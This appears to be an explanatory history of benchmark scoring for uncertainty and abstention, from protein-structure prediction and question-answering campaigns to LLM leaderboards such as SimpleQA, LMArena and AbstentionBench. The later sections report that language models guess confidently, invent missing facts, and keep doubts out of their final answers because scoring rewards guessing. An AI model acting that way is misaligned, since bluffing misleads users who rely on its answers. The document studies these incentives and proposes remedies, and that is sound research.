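If a residue is 10 ångströms out of place and the group estimated 10, the residue scores 100 on this measure, even though its position is badly wrong. If the group estimated 1, it scores 24. The formula uses the plain difference rather than its square, so the group's best estimate is the median of the errors it considers possible. An unsquared difference pushed forecasters towards certainty in the earlier rain example, but it doesn't here because the group is estimating a distance rather than the chance of an event.

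The ranking formula weakened this incentive somewhat. Assessors converted each group's result on each measure into the number of standard deviations above the average, then set negative values to zero so that groups would not be afraid to try new methods. A group with terrible error estimates therefore got the same score for them as a group with average ones.

Even so, the estimates affected which groups ranked highest. *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction* shows that the 2016 ranking under the assessors' formula differed from the ranking by GDT_TS. Under the formula, one of the collaborative's entries reached the top 20 by selecting from models that another group's server had generated, but the server itself did not make the top 20.

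### AlphaFold 2's confidence values

AlphaFold 2 gives every residue a confidence value from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. pLDDT predicts the residue's score on another measure, lDDT, which measures how closely the distances between nearby atoms match those in the experimental structure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the developers trained a separate part of the network to make this prediction, using experimental structures as the answers.

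AlphaFold's developers argue in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that predictions need a well-calibrated confidence measure for each part of the structure to be useful in practice. They compared AlphaFold's confidence measure, pLDDT, with the actual scores for 10,215 protein chains they had kept aside and found it well calibrated. Simpkin and colleagues, who assessed the 2022 round independently, also found that methods like those behind the public AlphaFold database gave notably accurate confidence estimates.

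That database holds more than 200 million structures and colours each residue by its confidence.

| pLDDT | Confidence | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 and above | very high | dark blue |
| 70 to 90 | high | cyan |
| 50 to 70 | low | yellow |
| below 50 | very low | orange |

A biologist who wants to know how a mutation affects a protein can check whether that part of the structure is blue or orange before drawing conclusions. Low confidence can also be informative, since it often marks linkers and other stretches that have no fixed shape. But the confidence values cover only local accuracy, as *Fold or flop* points out. Two halves of a protein can both be dark blue even if AlphaFold 2 has placed them wrongly relative to each other.

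Crystallographers use the values in *molecular replacement*, where a predicted structure is the starting point for interpreting X-ray measurements. A badly placed section can spoil the calculation, so they often delete residues that score below 70 first. With other kinds of error estimate, they can instead spread each doubtful atom over its possible positions, which gives it less influence. Lupas and his colleagues had failed for almost a decade to solve one protein's structure from their X-ray data, but solved it readily with AlphaFold 2's models.

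### The test or the users

DeepMind competed in CASP in 2018 and 2020, when error estimates made up a third and then a quarter, respectively, of a main ranking, so it had a reason to produce good ones. CASP's scoring may explain AlphaFold 2's confidence values, and ImageNet's may explain the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found.

The evidence suggests that users' needs encouraged error estimates at least as much as CASP's scoring did. In 2020, CASP asked for errors in ångströms, while AlphaFold 2's own scale was pLDDT. The organisers switched to pLDDT for the 2022 round, changing the test to match the system. The developers also justified the values by their usefulness to biologists. Crystallographers needed error estimates regardless of how CASP ranked predictions. Croll and colleagues report that estimates became much more common after 2006, the year the assessors began testing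 whether predictions could help solve crystal structures. They give no yearly figures, though, so much of the increase may have come only after 2016, when the estimates counted for a third of the score.

Error estimates also help a group make more accurate predictions. CASP groups may submit five models of a protein and must name one as their first choice, so a group that can tell which of its models are best scores higher on GDT_TS. Croll and colleagues list this among the reasons for the progress in 2016. An ImageNet team had less use for calibrated probabilities, because it only needed the right label among its top five.

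The outputs also differ. A predicted structure that is wrong in a few places is still valuable if its user knows which places to ignore. An ImageNet label is either right or wrong, and nobody acted on the labels that teams submitted to the challenge. Guo and colleagues had practical uses in mind, such as self-driving cars, which should rely on their other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low.

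No experiment separates these explanations, because CASP had both the scoring and the users, and the ImageNet challenge had neither. There is also no record of how well calibrated the ImageNet entries were from year to year, and no account from DeepMind of how much CASP's formula influenced its design. The best-supported conclusion is only that CASP's predictors could report their doubts for twenty years before the 2016 formula gave those reports a third of the score, and that crystallographers already had a practical use for the reports by then.

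## Reading tests with credit for unanswered questions, 2009 to 2021

After TREC dropped its confidence-weighted score in 2003, the organisers of two other question answering tests tried to reward abstention. In 2009, a European campaign adopted a score that gave partial credit for unanswered questions. In 2018, researchers at Stanford University kept the usual scores of a popular reading test but added more than 50,000 questions that had no answer.

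### The c@1 measure

The European tests were part of the Cross Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), which had run question answering tasks in several languages since 2003. *Evaluating Multilingual Question Answering Systems at CLEF* (Forner, Giampiccolo and colleagues, 2010) reports that accuracy was the main score from 2004 to 2008.

CLEF had already tried scoring confidence in a small pilot task in 2004. Each system attached a number from 0 to 1 to every answer, and the K1 measure added that number for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence s therefore earned s × (2p − 1) on average. A system maximized its average score by stating 1 whenever p was above one half and 0 otherwise, so K1, which was little used, did not reward systems for stating their confidence accurately.

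In 2009 the organisers started a task called ResPubliQA, with 500 questions about European Union legislation. A system returned either a paragraph containing the answer or the code "NOA", for "no answer". Every question had an answer in the documents, so "NOA" meant only that the system withheld an answer, unlike "NIL" at TREC, which a system used to assert that no answer existed.

The new main score was c@1, which Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) describe in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*. It credits each unanswered question at the system's overall accuracy:

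c@1 = (1/n) × (correct + unanswered × correct/n),

where n is the number of questions. Suppose a system answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its c@1 is 0.50, the same as its accuracy. A second system answers 70, gets 45 right and leaves 30 blank. Each blank earns 45/100 of a point, so the score is (45 + 30 × 0.45)/100 = 0.585. The second system ranks higher with five fewer correct answers, because it gave 25 wrong answers and the first gave 50.

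To reach this formula, Peñas and Rodrigo started from a fixed penalty of one point per error. As the first section explained, that penalty ranks systems in the same order as giving half a point for each blank. They objected that the half point was arbitrary, and that every system received the same credit for each blank however badly it did on the questions it answered.

They also considered crediting blanks at the system's accuracy on only the questions it answered, which would be 45/70 in the example. A system could then get a perfect score by answering one question it was sure of and leaving the rest blank. Under c@1, that system would score about 0.02 on a test of 100 questions, and a system that answered nothing would score 0.

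Credit for unanswered questions was meant to change how systems were built as well as reduce wrong answers. Question answering systems of the time worked in stages, finding passages, extracting possible answers and then ranking them. Errors compounded, so three stages that were each 80% accurate would be only 51% accurate overall. Peñas and Rodrigo thought systems needed another component, *answer validation*, to judge whether a proposed answer was right and whether to keep searching, but scoring by accuracy gave developers little reason to build one.

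Giving credit for unanswered questions did not make the results less reliable. Peñas and Rodrigo compared runs from 2009 on random halves of the questions. Under both c@1 and accuracy, two scores had to differ by 0.09 for 95% confidence that the higher-scoring run was better.

### Why a weak system gains little

A fixed penalty sets one confidence threshold for everyone, but under c@1 the threshold depends on how good the system is. Suppose a system has C correct answers and U blanks. If it answers one of the blanks with probability p of being right, its expected score goes from C(n + U)/n² to (C + p)(n + U − 1)/n². Answering therefore pays when

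p > C/(n + U − 1).

For the system with 45 correct answers and 30 blanks, the threshold is 45/129, or about 35%. With 10 correct answers and the same number of blanks, it would be about 8%.

On a multiple-choice test with five options, a weak system may therefore score higher by guessing at random than by leaving questions unanswered. Two systems might each answer some questions correctly every time and be able to do no better than chance on the rest.

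| Answers known out of 100 | c@1, rest left blank | Expected c@1, rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

With a fixed penalty of one point, both systems would do better to leave the rest blank. But with this penalty, many systems would score below one that never answers. The c@1 measure avoids that problem by giving weak systems hardly any credit for unanswered questions.

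### What the CLEF groups did with the option

Peñas and Rodrigo give the results of four runs from 2009, two on Romanian documents and two on German ones. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows what each run would have scored with a penalty of one point per error.

| Run | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy | c@1 | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, with blanks | 237 | 156 | 107 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
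| Romanian, no blanks | 236 | 264 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| German, with blanks | 187 | 230 | 83 | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| German, no blanks | 189 | 311 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.24 |

The two Romanian runs had the same accuracy over all the questions, but the first was right on 60% of those it answered and the second on 47%. Under the fixed penalty, three of the four runs would have ranked below a system that returned nothing. Because the runs came from different systems, the table does not show how well either system picked the questions to leave blank.

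Under the guidelines for ResPubliQA (2010), a system that returned "NOA" could also submit the answer it was withholding, and the organisers would then calculate a second score as if it had answered. A system could lower its score by withholding correct answers, as the guidelines noted.

From 2011 to 2013 CLEF ran a harder task, QA4MRE, which resembled a school reading test. In 2012 systems read 16 documents and answered ten questions about each, with five options per question. *Overview of QA4MRE at CLEF 2012* (Peñas, Hovy and colleagues, 2012) reports 43 runs from 11 groups, with a mean c@1 of 0.26, where random guessing would have scored 0.20. The organisers set the pass mark at 0.5. One run passed, with 0.65, and the next best scored 0.40.

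Systems left about 17% of the questions blank. The published scores for each document also show roughly how many runs left questions blank, because a run that answers all ten questions can score only a multiple of 0.1. A score of 0.77, for example, requires seven right answers and one blank. By this test, at least 23 of the 43 runs, from seven of the 11 groups, left questions blank. Those 23 runs averaged 0.24, and the other 20 averaged 0.29.

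The groups also differed in their methods, and the best run left blanks, so the gap does not mean that leaving blanks lowered the scores. But the average run had almost nothing to gain from them. It got about 24% of the questions right, and with 17% blank its threshold was about 20%. That is the chance of picking the right option at random, so even a random guess was worth about as much as a blank.

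Peñas and colleagues were dissatisfied for a different reason: most systems chose the option most similar to the text without checking whether any option was right. The organisers concluded that partial credit for blanks "is not enough". They proposed adding "None of the answers above are correct" as the last option for every question and making it the right choice for up to 40% of them. A system would then have to reject wrong answers to do well, though one that always chose the new option could score 40%.

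### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

The Stanford researchers had a similar complaint about their own test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016. It gave a system a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question whose answer was a word or phrase in the paragraph. By 2018 some systems gave the exact reference answer more often than people did. But every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system only had to find the phrase that seemed most related to the question.

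*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. Online workers wrote the questions, each of which had to be relevant to a paragraph that contained something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, and a system that misread the paragraph would give the name of the 1940 act.

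The new test kept the old one's main metrics, which were the share of exact matches and an F-measure (F1) based on the words an answer shares with the reference. For an unanswerable question, abstaining scored 1 and any answer scored 0. The table gives F1 scores on the old and new tests for three systems, which the researchers trained separately for each test. BNA and DocQA are earlier reading systems, and ELMo is a language model that gives DocQA better representations of words.

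| System | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| BNA | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 |
| DocQA with ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 |
| Never answering | 0 | 48.9 |

The best system had trailed people by 5.4 points and now trailed them by 23.2. It scored only 17.4 points higher than a system that never answered, because almost half of the test questions were unanswerable. The systems lost points because they now also had to detect when a question had no answer.

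The human figure needs some caution because it comes from a majority vote of about five workers, a tougher standard than the single person behind the older figure. Also, in a sample of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions, 7 had an answer.

### Nine months to the human score

Systems quickly closed the gap with human scores. In autumn 2018 Google released BERT, a neural network that first learns from a large amount of ordinary text and then trains on a specific task. Its developers reported an F1 of 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0. In March 2019, nine months after the dataset's release, a BERT-based entry from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK narrowly passed the human scores on the public leaderboard. By 2021 the best entries had an F1 of about 93.

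BERT scored every possible phrase in the paragraph and also scored "no answer". It abstained unless the best phrase's score exceeded the "no answer" score by a certain margin. Developers chose the margin that gave the best F1 on practice questions, much as Rajpurkar and colleagues had set the thresholds for their own systems. Some leading entries added a verifier, a component that checked the proposed answer against the paragraph, similar to the answer validation that the CLEF organisers had wanted.

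Most of the improvement probably came from better language models, which also raised scores on many other tests. But SQuAD 2.0's training data mattered too, because it included 43,498 unanswerable questions. A network trained only on the old version would have answered all of them.

### Cues that gave the questions away

A system can also recognise an unanswerable question from patterns in how people or programs write such questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues found this problem in earlier datasets. In one, a program had made unanswerable questions by pairing questions with new passages, and 65% of the passages contained nothing that looked like an answer.

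"Know What You Don't Know" (2018) tested two automatic ways of making unanswerable questions for SQuAD. One paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article, and the other changed names, numbers or adjectives in an answerable question. The best system had an F1 of 83.0 with the first kind and 89.6 with the second, but only 67.6 with unanswerable questions written by people. A high score on the automatic questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can recognise a missing answer.

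The human-written questions also had regularities. In the sample of 100, workers had swapped a name, number or date in 21, used an antonym in 20, and added or removed a negation in 9. If people put "never" into unanswerable questions more often than into answerable ones, a network can learn to treat the word as a sign that a question is unanswerable, without checking the paragraph. A high score on more questions written by the same workers could not rule that out, so the better test is whether the skill helps on different data.

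### Whether the skill transferred

Two of the three researchers behind SQuAD 2.0 worked on such a test. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a system that should abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong. They trained BERT on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, and tested it on questions drawn half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which included trivia questions and questions about news stories. All the test questions had answers.

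The system answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in the other datasets. Its confidence did not fall enough to match. When it gave an answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar data. Using a single confidence threshold to decide when to answer therefore led to too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

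As a remedy, they trained a *calibrator*, a small separate program that predicts whether an answer is right. It used only the passage length, the answer length and the network's five highest probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and a second dataset, different from the one in the test. The table shows each method's coverage at two levels of accuracy on the answered questions.

| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
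|---|---|---|
| The network's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and other data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect choice of what to answer | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training on some unfamiliar data helped, even though the test used different unfamiliar data. Most of the possible improvement was still missing, especially at 90% accuracy. The benefit also depended on how similar the two unfamiliar datasets were, and no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

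These figures somewhat understate how well the calibrator worked. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers that had been marked wrong. They found 62 of them acceptable, for instance because an answer had one more word than the reference answer.

They then replaced the network with one trained on SQuAD 2.0. This hardly improved the choice of which questions to answer, which suggests that training on unanswerable questions had done little to help the network detect its own likely errors. On a measure that averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, the calibrator scored 18.4 with the new network and 18.5 with the old one. Without the calibrator, the new network did slightly worse than the old one, at 20.8 against 20.5.

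The skill did not transfer in the other direction either. When the researchers used the calibrator to identify unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, it scored 54.0% on exact match, barely above the 48.9% it would have scored by never answering.

This was one network on six datasets, and a larger model might have behaved differently. But the scoring rule may explain the result. Suppose a system assigns a 10% probability to the paragraph containing no answer, and a 20% probability to its best phrase being right. Under the exact-match score, abstaining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.2, so the system should answer even though it is probably wrong. SQuAD 2.0 gave credit for "no answer" when the paragraph lacked the answer, but counted it as an error when the answer was there and the system could not find it.

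Unanswerable questions from real users also come in more kinds than those in SQuAD 2.0. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) points out that earlier work had treated unanswerable questions as one kind. In a sample of 100 unanswerable queries from a search engine, 20 were not questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages and found that some rested on a false premise, some were too vague to interpret, and others had an answer on the web that the search had missed. A useful system would correct the premise, ask what the user meant or search again, but SQuAD 2.0 gave no credit for any of these.

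### A small campaign and a dominant test

SQuAD 2.0 changed what many more researchers worked on. Its makers ran the official leaderboard and made the new version its primary test, so groups that wanted to keep competing there had to deal with unanswerable questions. They also had to abstain on some questions to do well, because a system that answered every question could score at most 51.1. Under c@1, by contrast, a system could answer everything and still get a perfect score, and at least a third of the groups in QA4MRE seem to have left few or no questions blank.

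CLEF's organisers could also impose a new score, but only on about a dozen groups. Participation had already fallen from 30 groups in 2006 to 21 in 2008, before c@1 was introduced, and it fell to 12 in 2009. Forner and colleagues attribute the 2009 drop to that year's new challenges, which included a switch from news and Wikipedia to legal documents, so it is impossible to tell whether the new score deterred anyone. *Overview of ResPubliQA 2010* (2010) counts 13 groups the following year.

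The smaller campaign, CLEF, came closer to rewarding systems for admitting uncertainty. Under its c@1 score, a blank could mean "I am not sure", and it earned some credit even when the question had an answer. But most CLEF systems were too inaccurate to gain much from this, and the campaign ended in 2013, before neural networks made reading systems accurate enough for the credit to matter. The test that most of the later, much better systems competed on gave credit for a blank only when the question could not be answered from the paragraph.

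## Language model leaderboards and the case that they reward guessing, 2020 to 2026

Until about 2020, a research group usually trained a separate system for each test, as the groups competing on SQuAD did. Large language models made that unnecessary, because one model could attempt almost any test from written instructions. Developers began to publish a single model's scores on many tests, and a few tests became standard. MMLU, from 2020, has multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects. GSM8K, from 2021, has school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, from the same year, has tasks that require writing short programs. SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields.

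These tests cover different subjects, but nearly all use the same kind of score. Leaderboards rank models by accuracy or, on programming tests, by pass rate, which is the share of problems for which the model's program passes a set of automatic checks. A reply of "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

### How scores influence development

For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked with AI models in research, product development or policy. One research team leader said that a paper whose method "doesn't beat the benchmark" would not get published. A research scientist in product development said that when a score fell, colleagues looked for the mistake, sometimes late at night, and tried to "slip in another checkpoint" (another saved version of the model) before the release.

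Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low benchmark score is more likely to stop a model than a high score is to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark, and several interviewees relied on their own tests or on trials with people. If the conclusion is right, abstention is at a disadvantage, because a new model that declines more questions than the old one can look faulty.

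Developers also train models on some benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that when developers train on GSM8K, only a number that matches the answer key earns a reward, so training never strengthens a refusal to answer.

AI developers then publicize the same scores. According to Kalai and colleagues, Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro listed results on MMLU, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published similar figures.

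### Errors left by pretraining

Kalai and colleagues released their argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in May 2026. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The argument starts with *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They show that this stage leaves a model prone to error even if every statement in the text is true.

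The proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true ones from the training text and half are plausible false ones chosen at random. The model's own probabilities can sort the pile. If E is the number of plausible false statements, the sorter accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The main inequality is then

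rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and how often they occur in the training text.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a false statement that the sorter accepts. Such a statement makes up 1/(2E) of the pile, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. True statements that the sorter rejects matter too, because a model that gives them too little probability must give the rest to other statements. V/E is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where every right date has 364 wrong ones. δ is usually small after pretraining because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

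If a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will produce false ones. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know the ones it has seen. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The capitals of countries occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

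Rare facts are only one source of error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, though real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would. Models have also miscounted the letters in a word because they process text in chunks of several letters.

The inequality does not apply in the same way to a finished chatbot, because developers train the model further after pretraining and can teach it to say "I don't know" where it would otherwise invent a date. The rest of the argument is about why they have not done this more thoroughly.

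### Why further training has not removed the guessing

Scoring by accuracy gives a model no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a model might have about the answer, provided that the scorer marks at least one answer correct and never gives credit for abstaining. On every test of this kind, a model that admits uncertainty whenever it should will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses instead.

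Many published tests specifically measure hallucination, the confident production of plausible falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that another one would help much. They argue that one extra test is enough to discourage a habit like opening replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly all of them. They also cite the observation in Stanford's yearly AI Index for 2025 that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". They therefore want the main tests to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question.

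Kalai and colleagues prove their claims about pretraining and binary scoring mathematically, and the proofs are sound under their assumptions. They have less evidence for their claim about how companies behave, which is that ordinary tests outweigh hallucination tests. They support it mainly by showing how few popular tests give credit for uncertainty.

### A survey of ten benchmarks

The tests came from four sources. Two were leaderboards that combine several tests: the Capabilities board of HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have their own leaderboards.

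| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | multiple-choice accuracy | none |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | multiple-choice accuracy | none |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | multiple-choice accuracy | none |
| BBH | 23 varied hard tasks | multiple choice or exact match | none |
| MATH (level 5) | competition mathematics | match with the right answer | none |
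| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | match with the right answer | none |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | automatic checks | none |
| SWE-bench | repairing software | program passes tests | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | accuracy | none |
| WildBench | requests from real users | rating by a language model | partial |

Even WildBench may reward guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

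This is a small sample, and the researchers who chose it were arguing for reform. But they picked prominent leaderboards, and Ravikumar found the same pattern in MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. There are exceptions further down the list, such as BBQ, a test of social bias on HELM's safety leaderboard. The right answer in BBQ is often that the text doesn't give enough information. For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb.

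### SimpleQA and the score that people quote

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test that allows models to abstain. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. A language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

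Wei and colleagues used an F-score as their single score, combining the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They warned that it still encourages some guessing. As with the similar formula used at the Message Understanding Conferences, answering raises the score whenever the chance of being right is above half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, that threshold is only about 19%. Wei and colleagues also described a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which avoids this problem but requires someone to choose a somewhat arbitrary penalty size.

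Ravikumar later applied fixed penalties to their results. The table gives five of the eight models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −43.3 |
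| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but falls behind Claude 3 Haiku when each wrong answer loses one point, although Haiku answers far fewer questions correctly. When each wrong answer loses two points, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first of the eight models with only 5.7% of questions answered correctly. A model that never answered would outscore all eight at either penalty. Accuracy does not show that GPT-4o got 61% of the questions wrong, while a two-point penalty rewards models mainly for attempting few questions.

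The example that Kalai and colleagues used in a post on OpenAI's website needs a much smaller penalty. They compared two of the company's models from 2025. GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer one, answered 22% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With a penalty of L per error, GPT-5-thinking-mini leads when

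22 − 26L > 24 − 75L,

which means when L is above 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks that an error is even a twentieth of a point worse than an abstention should prefer the newer model.

The exact figures depend on the run. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2026 paper, the newer model got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. With these figures, the newer model scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. When they told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, both answered almost every question, and the newer model came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. The older model's lead in correct answers had therefore come from guessing more often.

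People often quote accuracy on SimpleQA anyway. Kalai and colleagues give Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Google researchers have published a corrected set of 1,000 of the questions and kept the F-score. The research group Epoch AI runs this test independently but reports only the share of correct answers, because that is easier to interpret. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI has also told every model since August 2026 that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carry no penalty. This makes scores easier to compare as a measure of knowledge, but they no longer indicate whether a model would have admitted ignorance on its own.

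### Calibration beside the headline metric

HELM reported calibration from its start in 2022, alongside accuracy and several other measures. By June 2025, however, its website listed the Capabilities leaderboard first, which ranks models on five tests from the table above and does not score calibration. Ravikumar considers HELM evidence that publishing an additional measure does not change what developers compete on.

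Humanity's Last Exam requires models to state their confidence and reports calibration error alongside accuracy. When Kalai and colleagues surveyed it in June 2025, no reported accuracy was above 30%, and most models had calibration errors above 70% because they were highly confident in nearly all their answers, most of which were wrong. Accuracy has risen substantially since then and is still the test's primary metric.

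Calibration error would also make a poor headline metric by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that got every question wrong with 0% confidence in each answer would have a perfect calibration error of zero. A model that got every question right with 0% confidence would have the worst possible score. Users might also ignore the stated confidence and act on a wrong answer.

Models have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Wei and colleagues found that answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, although stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy. When the researchers asked each question 100 times, the answers a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

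### Rankings by user preference

LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

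A vote can punish an error, but only if the voter notices it. Suppose that one model guesses and the other replies "I don't know". Suppose also that visitors choose the guess unless they recognise it as wrong. If the guess has probability p of being right and visitors notice a share d of wrong answers, the guess wins with probability

1 − d × (1 − p).

If visitors notice fewer than half of the errors, guessing wins most of the votes even when every guess is wrong. If they notice 85%, roughly the rate that Hirschman and Pao found for air travel queries, guessing wins most of the votes only when more than about 41% of guesses are right. A preference ranking therefore penalises errors more than an accuracy score does when visitors know the subject, and rewards bluffing when they don't. Real visitors are less predictable than this, and some will prefer a reply that admits uncertainty.

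They also respond to things other than truth. Longer replies with more headings and lists tended to win, so in 2024 the organisers introduced a correction for length and formatting. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top. The public version later ranked far lower.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, tests how this training affects abstention. It combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer and others rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to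 give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. A language model marked the replies and agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often when they should have abstained. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the focus of their training. The researchers had made some of these questions by deleting information needed to solve a problem, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Their written working often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

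When one of the models, s1.1, could write up to 4,096 tokens (chunks of text) of working instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Larger models were not reliably better at abstaining either, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

The study also followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Learning from example conversations and from human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches a model to give definite answers to every question.

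Two pairs of models and one step-by-step case are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on half of SimpleQA, so reasoning training does not always remove abstention. But later work has found related failures. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but still fail to abstain. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models struggled to decline to answer when the documents supplied with a question were flawed. Nobody appears to have published AbstentionBench results for models from late 2026.

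### How much leaderboards are to blame

Some researchers think hallucination is unavoidable however models are scored. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) list scoring that rewards guessing as one of four sources of hallucination, but also prove that any model must be wrong on some questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. One of the proofs, for instance, concerns a model that must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether any given computer program will eventually stop. A model that may also decline can avoid false answers, though it still can't answer every question.

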